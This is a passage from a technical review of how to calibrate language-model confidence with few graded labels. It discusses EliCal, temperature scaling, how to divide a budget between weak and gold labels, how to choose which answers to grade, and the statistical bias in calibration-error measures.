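| 2 | 0.680 | 0.707 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.845 |
| 10 | 0.728 | 0.714 | 0.845 |
| 20 | 0.736 | 0.712 | 0.844 |

Agreement measured with two samples is a poor signal for any one question, because it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. But the noise averages out over half a million questions, much as it does in BASC. With two samples, the trained predictor ranked answers better than the agreement scores it learned from. Two samples per question plus the main answer come to 1.7 million responses, instead of 12 million.

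EliCal might also work with fewer than 560,000 ungraded questions, because adding questions improved the first stage's ranking by less and less. But that experiment measured only the first stage, so it doesn't show how many ungraded questions EliCal needs before 1,000 gold labels are enough. Someone with 5,000 questions in a specialised field can't assume that the result for 560,000 applies.

### Ninety-eight percent of what?

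Ni and colleagues report about 98% of the performance of full supervision with 0.18% of the labels. The 98% is their AUROC of 0.844 divided by the 0.862 from full supervision. But random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, so it would score 58% by the same calculation, and training on 1,000 labels alone would score 85%.

Measuring from 0.5 is fairer. EliCal with 1,000 labels then gets 0.344 out of 0.362, or 95%, while label-only training gets 65%. By the same calculation, EliCal gets 93% on both larger Qwen models and 89% on Llama3-8B. These are still good results for so few labels, and the corrected baseline makes EliCal's advantage over label-only training look larger.

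Llama3-8B is the weakest case. EliCal is 0.037 short of full supervision there, twice the gap for Qwen2.5-7B. Sampling 20 answers and measuring their agreement, with no gold labels at all, ranked Llama's answers better than EliCal did on three of the five datasets:

- 0.805 against 0.749 on Natural Questions;
- 0.904 against 0.851 on TriviaQA;
- 0.836 against 0.817 on HotpotQA.

On the first two datasets, repeated sampling beat even label-only training with all 567,647 labels, which scored 0.790 and 0.860. Ni and colleagues call the fully supervised results an upper bound, but that bound can only apply to predictors that see just the question, and repeated sampling also uses the answers. It requires 20 extra responses for every new question, plus comparisons between them, whereas EliCal needs one pass over the question. For a system that handles a few hundred important questions a day, that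 much sampling could well be practical, and the case for using EliCal on Llama would then depend on the other two datasets.

### What the first stage teaches

The averages conceal large differences between datasets. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Dataset | Agreement | First stage alone | Label-only, 1,000 | EliCal, 1,000 | Label-only, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.688 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
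| Natural Questions | 0.807 | 0.779 | 0.722 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
| HotpotQA | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.743 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| ParaRel | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.881 |
| 2Wiki | 0.554 | 0.544 | 0.762 | 0.821 | 0.840 |

The TriviaQA results fit the hypothesis well. Training on self-agreement alone reached 0.862, and the gold labels added only 0.013, so the predictor had already learned nearly all of its ranking from agreement.

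2Wiki is an exception, because there the model learned most of its confidence ranking from gold labels. Self-agreement predicted correctness barely better than guessing on this dataset, and so did the predictor after the first stage, with an AUROC near 0.54. The second stage raised AUROC to 0.82. Adjusting the level of a confidence the model could already express would not have done this, because applying an increasing function to a score doesn't change its ranking. The 1,000 gold labels were a random sample of the training questions, so only about 300 of them came from 2Wiki.

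Agreement was the wrong signal for these questions, but the information was also available in other ways. When Ni and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence in words, its AUROC on 2Wiki was 0.65, and ten examples in the prompt raised that to 0.73.

EliCal still beat label-only training by 0.06 on 2Wiki, even though its starting ranking there was nearly useless. One plausible explanation is that predicting agreement on half a million questions shapes the LoRA matrices so that the last layer carries useful information about questions, such as their topic or type. Training on gold labels can then reweight that information. If so, the first stage is closer to pretraining than to teaching a model to express its confidence. Ni and colleagues also compare the two stages to pretraining and fine-tuning.

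The label-only predictor may have done worse simply because it had too little training. It starts with an untrained output and untrained LoRA matrices, while EliCal has already trained both when its second stage begins. Ni and colleagues updated the weights after every eight batches of 16 questions, so one pass through 1,000 labels gives about eight updates. They partly address this problem by repeating the comparison with only the linear output trained, which leaves far fewer parameters to fit. EliCal stayed ahead, especially with few labels, although both methods did worse than with LoRA. A more direct test would train the label-only predictor on the same 1,000 labels for much longer, or run EliCal's first stage on shuffled agreement scores.

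Too little training can't be the whole explanation, because label-only training still did worse than EliCal on MMLU even with all the labels and thousands of updates. The pattern across datasets also suggests the content of the agreement signal matters. EliCal's lead over label-only training was largest on TriviaQA, at 0.19, where agreement ranked answers best. The lead was about 0.10 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 0.06 on the other two datasets. On Llama3-8B, the first stage slightly hurt results on 2Wiki, where EliCal scored 0.748 and label-only training scored 0.771.

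The number of gold labels that EliCal saves depends on how well agreement tracks correctness in a given field. Agreement may be a poor signal on hard material. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.20 between GPT-4.1's agreement and the correctness of its majority answer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, even though its answers agreed 89% of the time on average. Checking whether agreement is a good signal in a new field also takes some gold labels.

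### The level is cheap and the ranking is not

Ni and colleagues also tested two methods based on temperature scaling. Both show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct ("Yes" or "No"), and then adjust the probability of "Yes". Thermometer (2024) learns to set the temperature for each task using the model's internal activations. DACA, from the previous section, fits its temperature to a base model's probabilities and needs no gold labels. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on the datasets used for training.

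| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 20 samples | 0.16 | 0.736 |
| Thermometer | 0.06 | 0.595 |
| DACA | 0.10 | 0.677 |
| Label-only, 1,000 labels | 0.15 | 0.734 |
| EliCal, 1,000 labels | 0.05 | 0.844 |

Thermometer is almost as good as EliCal by ECE, but it has the worst AUROC of any method in the table. Ni and colleagues found that the fitted temperatures were very high, mostly between 5 and 10. A temperature of 5 turns a confidence of 99% into 71%, and a temperature of 10 turns it into 61%. Every confidence ends up in a narrow range not far from the model's overall accuracy, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are small, but the confidences are of little use for finding the wrong answers. The result is roughly Model A from the first section.

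(The two AUROCs are a little puzzling. A single temperature per dataset can't change the order of answers, so two methods that rescale the same "Yes" probability should rank them identically within each dataset. On MuSiQue, one of the new datasets, they scored 0.62 and 0.74. The two implementations must differ in more than the temperature.)

An ECE of 0.15, like the label-only predictor's, is easy to achieve. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy ranges from 32% on 2Wiki to 60% on TriviaQA. If its accuracy on the training questions is similar, a random sample of 1,000 labels would give an overall estimate of about 42%. Reporting 42% for every question would then give an average ECE of about 0.11 across the five test sets, which is lower than the label-only predictor's with the same labels and requires no training.

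Ni and colleagues suggest that label-only training with few labels captures only overall trends, such as average accuracy. By this estimate, it didn't capture even those very precisely. The predictor's output is an unrestricted sum that can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and nothing corrects it after training. Setting aside 100 of the 1,000 labels to fit a recalibration map would probably remove much of the error, since *BAS* found that 50 to 100 labels were enough to recalibrate other models' confidence with isotonic regression.

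EliCal's lower ECE therefore matters less than its higher AUROC, because a developer could close most of the ECE gap with a few dozen labels and a two-parameter curve. Such a curve would not raise the label-only AUROC from 0.734 to 0.844. Learning to rank that well took either hundreds of thousands of gold labels or 1,000 gold labels and half a million ungraded questions.

### The ground truth behind 1,000 labels

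Each of EliCal's 1,000 labels is a reference answer used to grade at least 20 responses, so the second stage trains on at least 20,000 verdicts. Ni and colleagues varied the number of samples only in the first stage, so they didn't test whether one verdict per question would have worked as well.

On trivia, one verdict per question might work almost as well as ten. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. It got all ten right on 48% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36%. For those questions, one verdict gives the same target as ten. Ni and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature, which makes answers vary more, but many of their 20,000 verdicts were probably redundant too. This may not hold for longer answers, since two legal memos on the same question can fail in different ways.

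Qwen2.5-32B graded the answers and, in the first stage, also judged whether two answers agreed. Its grades serve as the truth in both training and testing, so the scores don't reveal any consistent grading mistakes. In the experiment on the 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B graded its own answers. It had the reference answers, which makes this less circular, but a human audit of a few hundred grades would be reassuring.

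The largest use of labels that the headline figure of 1,000 leaves out is in choosing when to stop training. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the predictor. Ni and colleagues chose which one to use with the in-domain test set, which has 37,904 questions with reference answers, 38 times the headline figure. They also used a fifth of each test set, or about 7,600 of the in-domain questions, to set the cut-off for a second measure, the share of answers that the predictor correctly sorts into right and wrong.

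The in-domain scores are somewhat too high because the same questions were used to pick the checkpoint and to measure it. This probably doesn't explain EliCal's lead, since label-only training had the same advantage and EliCal also led on new datasets that weren't used to pick the checkpoint. But the new-dataset scores still depend on thousands of extra labels, which were used to pick the checkpoints.

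A developer with only 1,000 labels would have to hold some back to choose a checkpoint. Holding back 200, half for right answers and half for wrong ones, would leave 800 for training, and the AUROC measured on the 200 would typically be off by about 0.03. That is accurate enough to reject a very bad checkpoint but not to choose between two good ones. Fixing the training length in advance would avoid the need to choose a checkpoint, but the predictor might be slightly worse.

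### Tests of the same idea in 2026

No other group appears to have published a replication of the 1,000-label result, but several 2026 papers test parts of the idea. They support the first stage more clearly than they support that specific number of labels.

Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B began with a plan registered in advance. It used fine-tuning to teach the model to state a confidence based on its ten sampled answers. Despite the title, the targets don't measure agreement. They count how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% confidence for none to 95% for all ten, so each one requires a reference answer. (This is also why the paper can report an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency". Agreement among 20 samples scored 0.90 on TriviaQA in Ni and colleagues' tests.)

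The registered plan failed. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. Nearly all of the remaining targets were close to 95%, so the model learned to state high confidence every time, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In a second run that wasn't part of the plan, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. When the same targets were shuffled among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement came from pairing each question with its own target, not from practice with the format.

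The retrained model stated only two confidences, 5% and 95%. Answers given 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers given 5% were right 22% of the time. The resulting ECE is about 0.18, which is large but easy to reduce. Grading 50 answers at each value and replacing the stated confidence with the measured accuracy would typically bring both confidences within about 6 percentage points of the true accuracy, and AUROC would stay at 0.774. The retraining also reduced the model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 57% to 50%. EliCal avoids that risk by training a separate output without changing how the model answers.

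A more direct comparison of training targets comes from Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They had Qwen3-14B answer TriviaQA questions with written-out reasoning, 20 times each. They replaced the confidence stated in each response with a new number, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of these edited responses. Only the source of the new number differed:

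- the share of the model's answers that matched this one;
- the share of the model's answers to the question that were correct;
- the output of a linear probe, trained on graded responses to 10,000 questions, that reads the model's activations just before the answer.

| Source of the stated confidence | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | New datasets AUROC | New datasets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.825 | 0.178 | 0.715 | 0.542 |
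| Agreement | 0.876 | 0.063 | 0.753 | 0.236 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.878 | 0.093 | 0.747 | 0.227 |
| Probe trained on gold labels | 0.928 | 0.024 | 0.783 | 0.113 |

The middle two rows support Ni and colleagues' hypothesis. Training on agreement gave the model as good a ranking as training on measured accuracy, which requires a reference answer for every question. On a second model, Ministral-3-8B, agreement gave a slightly worse ranking but a much lower ECE than measured accuracy on the new datasets (0.169 against 0.251).

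The probe in the last row also learned from gold labels, but its output was a better target than the measured accuracy itself. Xi and colleagues found that greater accuracy didn't explain this, because measured accuracy came closer to the model's true success rate on the training questions.

To find the reason, Xi and colleagues built mixed targets for Qwen3-14B. One kept the probe's ordering of the responses but used the values from measured accuracy, and it lowered ECE on the new datasets from 0.228 to 0.145. The other kept the ordering from measured accuracy but used the probe's values, and ECE stayed at 0.233. So the ordering made most of the difference. They suggest that the probe's ordering is easier to learn because it depends only on information in the model's activations. Measured accuracy also varies for reasons that the activations don't reflect, and the model can only memorise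 that variation question by question.

This method reverses EliCal's order by first training the probe on gold labels, then using it to produce as many targets as needed without more grading. Kale's distillation follows the same order, training a predictor to reproduce a gold-trained probe's output before the model answers. Kale's probe was trained on about 1,000 graded answers, and Xi and colleagues' probe on graded responses to 10,000 questions. Neither study shows how training the probe on fewer gold labels affects the final result. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders using the same 1,000 labels.

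*CALIBER* (2026) also trains in two stages, using reinforcement learning. The first stage rewards only the confidence the model gives before it reasons, and the second adds rewards for the confidence it gives later and for correct answers. This staging is meant to make training more stable, not to replace gold labels with a proxy.

In Xi and colleagues' tests, gold labels didn't solve the problem of repeated errors. On MMLU, they asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the gold-trained probe still gave it an average confidence of 0.67. They also found that agreement was sometimes too low. On 13% of questions, the probe's average output was far higher than the agreement among the answers. Agreement on those questions was 0.38 below the true accuracy, while the probe's output was close to it. The model trained on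 agreement learned this underconfidence too.

Another language model's judgments might be a cheaper replacement for the gold labels in the second stage. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested this replacement on a different method, which keeps a record of a model's past attempts and whether they succeeded, and looks up similar attempts to judge a new one. The other model judged the attempts without seeing the correct answers, and its judgments matched the gold labels 91% of the time. The resulting confidence had an AUROC of 0.871 and an ECE of 0.082, almost as good as with gold labels.

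Labels based on the model's own majority answer worked much less well. When the majority answer was wrong, they raised confidence by 0.13 to 0.25 compared with gold labels. AUROC fell by only 0.02 on tasks where the majority answer was right at least 86% of the time, but by 0.14 to 0.24 on tasks where it was often wrong.

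## Dividing a labelling budget and choosing which answers to grade

Having another model grade answers costs far less than having an expert do it, but the model is wrong more often. Someone with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each, which answers to grade, and when to stop.

### Three regimes for mixing cheap and gold labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the first decision by assuming that a gold label costs $1 and a weak label $0.10. The weak labels came from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels and then on gold labels for different examples, and tried many ways of dividing each budget. The tasks were language benchmarks converted to two-way classification. The budget included the labels used to decide when to stop training, unlike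 in the EliCal experiment.

Averaged over five tasks, the best division depended on the budget:

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels.
- From $256 to $512, it was best to buy both.
- From $1,024, it was best to buy only gold labels.

With $64, the choice is between 64 gold labels and 640 weak ones, and 64 examples are too few to train on. As the budget grows, the model learns most of what weak labels can teach it, and the next dollar does more good spent on gold. Once the budget covers enough gold labels to train the model fully, there is no reason to buy weak ones. Results for three of the tasks show the same progression:

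| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

With a budget of $257, the best mix is about 1,200 weak labels and 135 gold ones, which splits the money roughly in half. With a budget of $1,025, weak labels take only about 4% of the money.

Larger models seem to need fewer gold labels, which lowers these boundaries. On MMLU, 1,024 gold labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten gold labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so weak labels could add almost nothing. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because GPT-4o-mini differs from the Llama models in more than size.

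The study measures classification accuracy but does not test whether the resulting probabilities are calibrated. Its budget also leaves out the gold labels used to train the small model that served as the weak labeller, which numbered 8,000 for each task where enough existed. At $1 each, 8,000 labels would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the small model stands in for a cheap human grader, but anyone who had 8,000 gold labels would train on them directly.

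### Errors in cheap labels don't average out of a calibration map

Nobody appears to have repeated this analysis with calibration as the outcome. EliCal comes close because it combines a cheap signal with gold labels, but it fixes the number of questions given the cheap signal at half a million and doesn't account for their cost. The answer would probably be different for calibration, because a recalibration map reproduces the grader's bias however many verdicts it is fitted to.

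Suppose a model states 80% on a group of answers and is right on 80% of them. A cheap grader gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, equally often in both directions. It will mark as correct

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

of the answers. A map fitted to these verdicts lowers a perfectly calibrated confidence by six points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this effect, in which recalibrating toward annotators' labels makes calibration against the truth worse.

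If the grader's error rate $e$ is known, the calculation can be reversed:

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.80.$$

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that calibration needs only the average error rate within each group of similar confidence, which is much easier to estimate than it is to identify each wrong verdict. *LWCal* (2026) instead gives less weight to labels that conflict with the model's own score. That seems risky for an overconfident model, because a confident mistake that the grader correctly marked as wrong looks like a grading error. The paper includes a more cautious version for data with many such conflicts.

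Finding the error rate takes gold labels, so we again have to decide how to spend the budget. Suppose we have $200 for this group, at Mallen and Belrose's prices. Spending it all on gold buys 200 labels and gives a typical error of 2.8 percentage points. We could instead buy cheap verdicts on many answers and gold labels on some of them, then correct the average verdict by the average difference between verdict and gold label on the answers that have both. The best split is about 160 gold labels and 400 cheap verdicts, but the typical error is still 2.8 points. Giving the verdicts partial weight lowers it only to 2.6. If verdicts were free, 200 gold labels and unlimited verdicts would lower it to 2.2, which would take about 330 labels using gold alone.

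A grader that is wrong 10% of the time is therefore barely worth paying a tenth of the price of a gold label for this job, though it may well be worth using if it is nearly free. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies mixtures of cheap and expensive ratings for estimating a model's performance. It finds that whether a mixture is worthwhile depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are, how much the expensive ratings vary, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread over the inputs. When those errors are uneven, the money for gold labels can go to the inputs where the cheap rater is least reliable.

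Errors that follow a pattern also do more harm in training. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when Khan and Misri replaced 20% of Laya's training labels with random wrong options, and by 7.4 points when they instead used the option that earlier models tended to confuse with the right one. A real grader's mistakes may well be closer to the second kind. A model from another family disagreed with 33 of the multiple-choice labels in their test set, and in 16 of those cases it picked that confusable option.

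### Dividing gold labels between a better ranking and a threshold

Even if every label is gold, a second allocation problem remains, because training a correctness predictor and setting the level of its output take separate labels. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied how to split labels between the two, using five open models that answer questions about medical images.

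The measure is certified coverage, the share of answers a hospital could accept without review while being 95% confident that fewer than 20% of them are wrong. The study started with probes trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. The hospital could use all its own labels to set an acceptance threshold for one of these probes, or use half to train a new probe on medical questions and the other half to set the new probe's threshold.

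With 1,000 labelled questions from the SLAKE dataset, training a new probe raised certified coverage from 6.8% to 37.6% under one guarantee covering all five models. On PATH-VQA, a set of pathology questions, using every label to set the threshold certified nothing at any budget. With 2,500 labels, training a new probe certified 11.4%.

For a single model the answer could be the opposite. With 500 SLAKE labels, the old probe certified 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and the new one 5.1%. Its old ranking was already good, and halving the labels left too few to certify the new threshold. Across the ten combinations of five models and two kinds of probe on SLAKE, the better use shifted as the budget grew:

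| Labelled questions | All labels for the threshold did better | Training a new probe did better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 250 | 4 | 1 |
| 500 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |

An unequal split can work better than an equal one. At 500 labels, using a quarter for training and three-quarters for the threshold certified 14.5% across the five models, against 9.8% with an even split. The unequal split also produced a certificate in four of five random draws, compared with two for the even one. This fits earlier sections, where a poor ranking needs training data and a good one mostly needs a level. The budget excludes the 20,000 labels behind the original probes, as with Mallen and Belrose's 8,000. A language model graded the answers, so the certificates hold relative to its grades.

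### Choosing which answers to grade

Active learning tries to get more from each label by choosing which examples to label. Its best-known method, uncertainty sampling, picks those with the least certain predictions. Mallen and Belrose trained Llama-3 8B on weak labels, then bought gold labels for the examples whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. At $257 this gave 79% accuracy, compared with 77% for random selection. The standard deviations over three runs were 1 and 2 points, so the gain could be chance, and at every other budget the two methods tied. Graders must also wait until the first round of training is over.

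Grading the answers with confidence closest to 50% is nearly the worst choice for fitting a temperature. No temperature changes a confidence of 50%, so grading such an answer gives no information about which temperature is right. If the model is roughly calibrated, the information in one label is proportional to $\text{logit}(p)^2\,p(1-p)$. This is 0.04 at 60% confidence, 0.43 at 90% and 0.21 at 99%, so one label at 90% gives about as much information as eleven at 60%.

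Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024), in *Label with Confidence*, designed a selection method for calibration itself. Working at Amazon, they used a fine-tuned Llama2-7B to decide whether products belonged to a category. The method, surrogate-error sampling, has three steps:

1. Fit a temperature to labelled examples from similar, older tasks.
2. Apply it to the new task's unlabelled examples and record how far each confidence moves. This distance is the surrogate error, a guess at how wrong the raw confidence is.
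3. Choose more of the examples with a large surrogate error, either by sampling separately from each range of errors or by making an example's chance of selection proportional to its error.

They then fitted a slope and an offset for each option to the chosen examples. Averaged over twelve tasks, the calibration error, measured by a variant of ECE, was:

| Labels | Random | Sampled by range of surrogate error | Sampled in proportion to surrogate error |
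|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.038 |

The reported 46% reduction in error compares the 0.038 in the last row with the uncalibrated score's 0.070. Labelling 100 random examples reduced the error to 0.042, or by 40%, so choosing which examples to label added little. Neither version of the method was consistently better, and errors varied much more between tasks than between methods. The choice of calibration map mattered more, since fitting a single temperature to 100 random labels left an error of 0.058. With only ten labels, every method made calibration worse.

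### Repairing a selective sample

Choosing answers by how uncertain they look can also distort the calibration set. Selecting on some sign of difficulty other than the confidence can bias the measured accuracy at each confidence value, but selecting on the confidence alone does not. Even then, a map fitted mostly to low confidences has to extrapolate to high ones.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 90% confidence, and someone samples each question again to see whether the answers agree. They can afford to grade 100 of the 1,000, and they choose 80 of those from the answers that look doubtful.

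| Repeated answers | Number | Truly correct | Graded | Expected correct among graded | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 800 | 85% | 20 | 17 | 40 |
| Disagree | 200 | 40% | 80 | 32 | 2.5 |

The model's true accuracy is 76%, but only 49 of the 100 graded answers are correct on average. A calibration map fitted to those answers would turn a confidence of 90% into 49%, making the model badly underconfident instead of overconfident. Grading only the doubtful answers would give 40% instead of 49%.

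Inverse-probability weighting repairs this. Each graded answer counts as many times as the number of answers it represents, which is 1 divided by its chance $\pi_i$ of selection:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i} = \frac{17 \times 40 + 32 \times 2.5}{20 \times 40 + 80 \times 2.5} = \frac{760}{1{,}000} = 76\%.$$

The estimate from this selective sample has a higher variance because each of the 20 answers in the first row now stands for 40 others, so a single extra mistake among them lowers the estimate by 4 points. The typical error is 6.5 points, compared with 4.3 for a random sample of 100. The selective sample is therefore only about as precise as a random sample of 43.

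A better design would grade about 75 answers from the first row and 25 from the second, for a typical error of 3.8 points. Grading 80 and 20, in proportion to the size of the groups, gives 3.9. Favouring the doubtful answers therefore helps little here in setting the level of a confidence, though they may be the most useful ones for training a predictor.

The weights work only if every answer had a known, nonzero probability of being selected. Mallen and Belrose always took the most uncertain answers, so the others had zero probability of selection, and no weight can correct for their absence. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) shows the method working with known probabilities. It calibrates on past cases where the action taken matches the one its policy would choose, then uses the probabilities of those actions to correct for the selection.

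Calibration is harder when each choice of what to label depends on earlier labels. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) notes that adding adaptively chosen labels to a calibration set generally removes the justification for the usual statistical guarantee, and it keeps a separate random sample for auditing. For most projects, the simplest approach is probably to use the training labels where they help most and set aside a random sample for calibration.

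### When to stop

Grading until the results look good is another form of selection. If 70% of the answers in a group are correct, there is a 15% chance that at least nine of the first ten graded will be correct. A grader who would stop at that result, but otherwise grade more and check again, is even more likely to end with an estimate that is far too high.

*Provably Label-Efficient Conformal Prediction*, presented at ICML 2026, gives a stopping rule that avoids this problem. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. With too few calibration labels, the sets can become too large to be useful. The rule decides when to stop labelling by tracking how much each additional label is expected to improve future predictions. The coverage guarantee still holds, and under some conditions the rule does nearly as well as the best fixed number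 of labels chosen in hindsight. In tests on image classification and text labelling it saved "many labels", but the published summary gives no figure.

*Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) starts with a fixed calibration sample and grades only as many candidate answers as it takes to find the exact threshold that full grading would give. It can skip the rest because the threshold is one value in a sorted list of scores, and a score's exact value doesn't matter once it is known to fall above or below the threshold.

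*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses labels to choose between alternative outputs of an image classifier, and stops when the labels left in the budget couldn't change the choice. In one comparison, this took 140 labels on average, against 393 for a rule that waited for high confidence in the winner. Accuracy was practically the same, at 59.35% and 59.39%. But stopping early doesn't mean the choice is right. In another test, 75 randomly chosen labels left a 24% to 39% chance of picking the worse output.

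Being certain which option is better takes far more labels, especially when choosing between confidence scores. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) considers scores that rank the same answers differently. A user accepts answers from the most confident down to some cut-off, and the better score is the one that lets through fewer errors, averaged over every possible cut-off. Two classifiers that give identical answers are equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy takes no labels. But if one score ranks answer A above answer B, the other ranks B above A, and only one of the two answers is correct, nobody can tell which score is better without grading.

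Kuboyama's test stops when one score would be best however the remaining answers were graded, and it is valid however the graded answers were chosen. On ten comparisons with image classifiers, it needed 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. It needed 50% to 67% when any score within 0.0005 of the best was acceptable, on an error measure that runs from 0 to 0.5. The test needs this many labels because it has to allow for the least favourable outcome on every ungraded answer. A random sample could reveal a large difference between two scores with far fewer labels, but with some chance of choosing the wrong score.

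## How many labels it takes to check that confidence is calibrated

Checking calibration can take more labels than correcting it. Platt scaling assumes the correction is a curve with only two parameters, so every label helps to estimate them. The true curve may have a different shape, so a check has to estimate accuracy separately at different levels of confidence, and labels at one level give little information about the others.

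A check also has to rule out large errors, whereas a correction only has to be close on average. If the true accuracy is 70%, 84 labels give an estimate with a typical error of 5 percentage points, but it takes about 320 to be 95% sure that the error is no larger than that.

### Why a perfect model gets an imperfect score

Suppose a model's confidences all lie close to 80%, and it really is right 80% of the time at each of them. Someone grades 100 answers, sorts them by confidence into ten equal groups and computes the ECE. The true value is zero. But a group of ten answers will often contain seven or nine correct ones instead of eight, and ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so the chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. With $B$ groups, $n$ labels and accuracy $p$, the expected result is about

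$$\text{measured ECE} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The table compares this model with an overconfident one, which states about 90% and is also right 80% of the time.

| Labels | Measured ECE, perfect model | Measured ECE, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With 100 labels, the two models are hard to tell apart because either score typically varies by about 0.03 from one sample to the next. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy would work much better here. The accuracy of 100 answers usually falls within about 4 points of 80%, so an average confidence of 90% would look too high.

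In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found the same problem with realistic confidences. They copied the spread of confidences from an image classifier, simulated outcomes that made it perfectly calibrated, and measured the error on samples of 200 predictions divided into 15 groups. Across a million simulations, the measured error was consistently large, though the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so a small test set makes well and badly calibrated models look more alike than they are.

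This can lead people to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on ten image classifiers to find which worked best for each. The usual measure gave the same result as their best estimate of the truth for only three classifiers, while a less biased measure did so for seven. The less biased measure puts the same number of answers in every group and keeps adding groups for as long as accuracy rises with confidence.

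Their simulation is also a useful test for language models, because it needs only the model's confidences. A developer can assume the confidences are correct, randomly mark each answer right with probability equal to its confidence, and compute the ECE, repeating this many times. If the real ECE is no higher than most of the simulated ones, it isn't evidence of miscalibration.

### Errors that grouping hides

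Grouping can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose one group covers confidences from 80% to 90%. Half of its answers have a confidence of 82% and are right 92% of the time. The other half have a confidence of 88% and are right 78% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the measured gap would be zero even with unlimited labels, although every confidence is off by 10 points.

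Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, grouping can only hide error and never add it. Within each group,

$$|\text{average gap}| \le \text{average } |\text{gap}|,$$

because gaps in opposite directions cancel on the left but not on the right. Splitting the groups further can therefore only raise the measured error or leave it unchanged.

Any fixed set of groups, however fine, can miss calibration error. For any such set, Kumar and colleagues construct a case where the measured error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In that case, all the confidences are very close to 50%, and within each group the less confident answers are always right and the more confident ones always wrong.

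That case is contrived, but Kumar and colleagues found a milder version in practice. After Platt scaling, an ImageNet classifier had a calibration error of about 0.02 when measured with 15 groups. Finer groups gave a significantly higher figure, and they conclude that the true error was at least twice as large. They also measured calibration error on CIFAR-10, but with 8,000 images instead of 25,000, the error bars were too wide to tell whether the same was true there.

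Using fewer groups hides more error, but using more adds chance variation. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of groups that gives the least biased estimate grows with the number of labels, but also depends on the true calibration curve, which nobody knows in advance. Restricting the model to a few fixed confidence values, as the scaling-binning calibrator does, can avoid this choice because each group then contains only one value.

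### Subtracting the effect of chance

The bias from chance is partly correctable because its size is predictable. Random variation adds to each squared gap, on average, the sampling variance of that group's accuracy. An estimator from weather forecasting subtracts an estimate of this variance:

$$\hat{E}^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{B} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

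Here $n_m$ is the number of graded answers in group $m$. In the example with ten answers per group, chance adds an average of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016 to every squared gap, and the second term removes it. The remaining noise is positive in some groups and negative in others, so it partly cancels across groups. The bias in the usual estimate is proportional to $B/n$, but the remaining noise is proportional only to $\sqrt{B}/n$.

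Kumar and colleagues show that estimating the squared error to within half of its true value takes on the order of $B/E^2$ labels with the usual method and $\sqrt{B}/E^2$ with the debiased one, where $E$ is the root-mean-square calibration error. These figures omit constants and logarithms, and assume that no group is much smaller than the rest.

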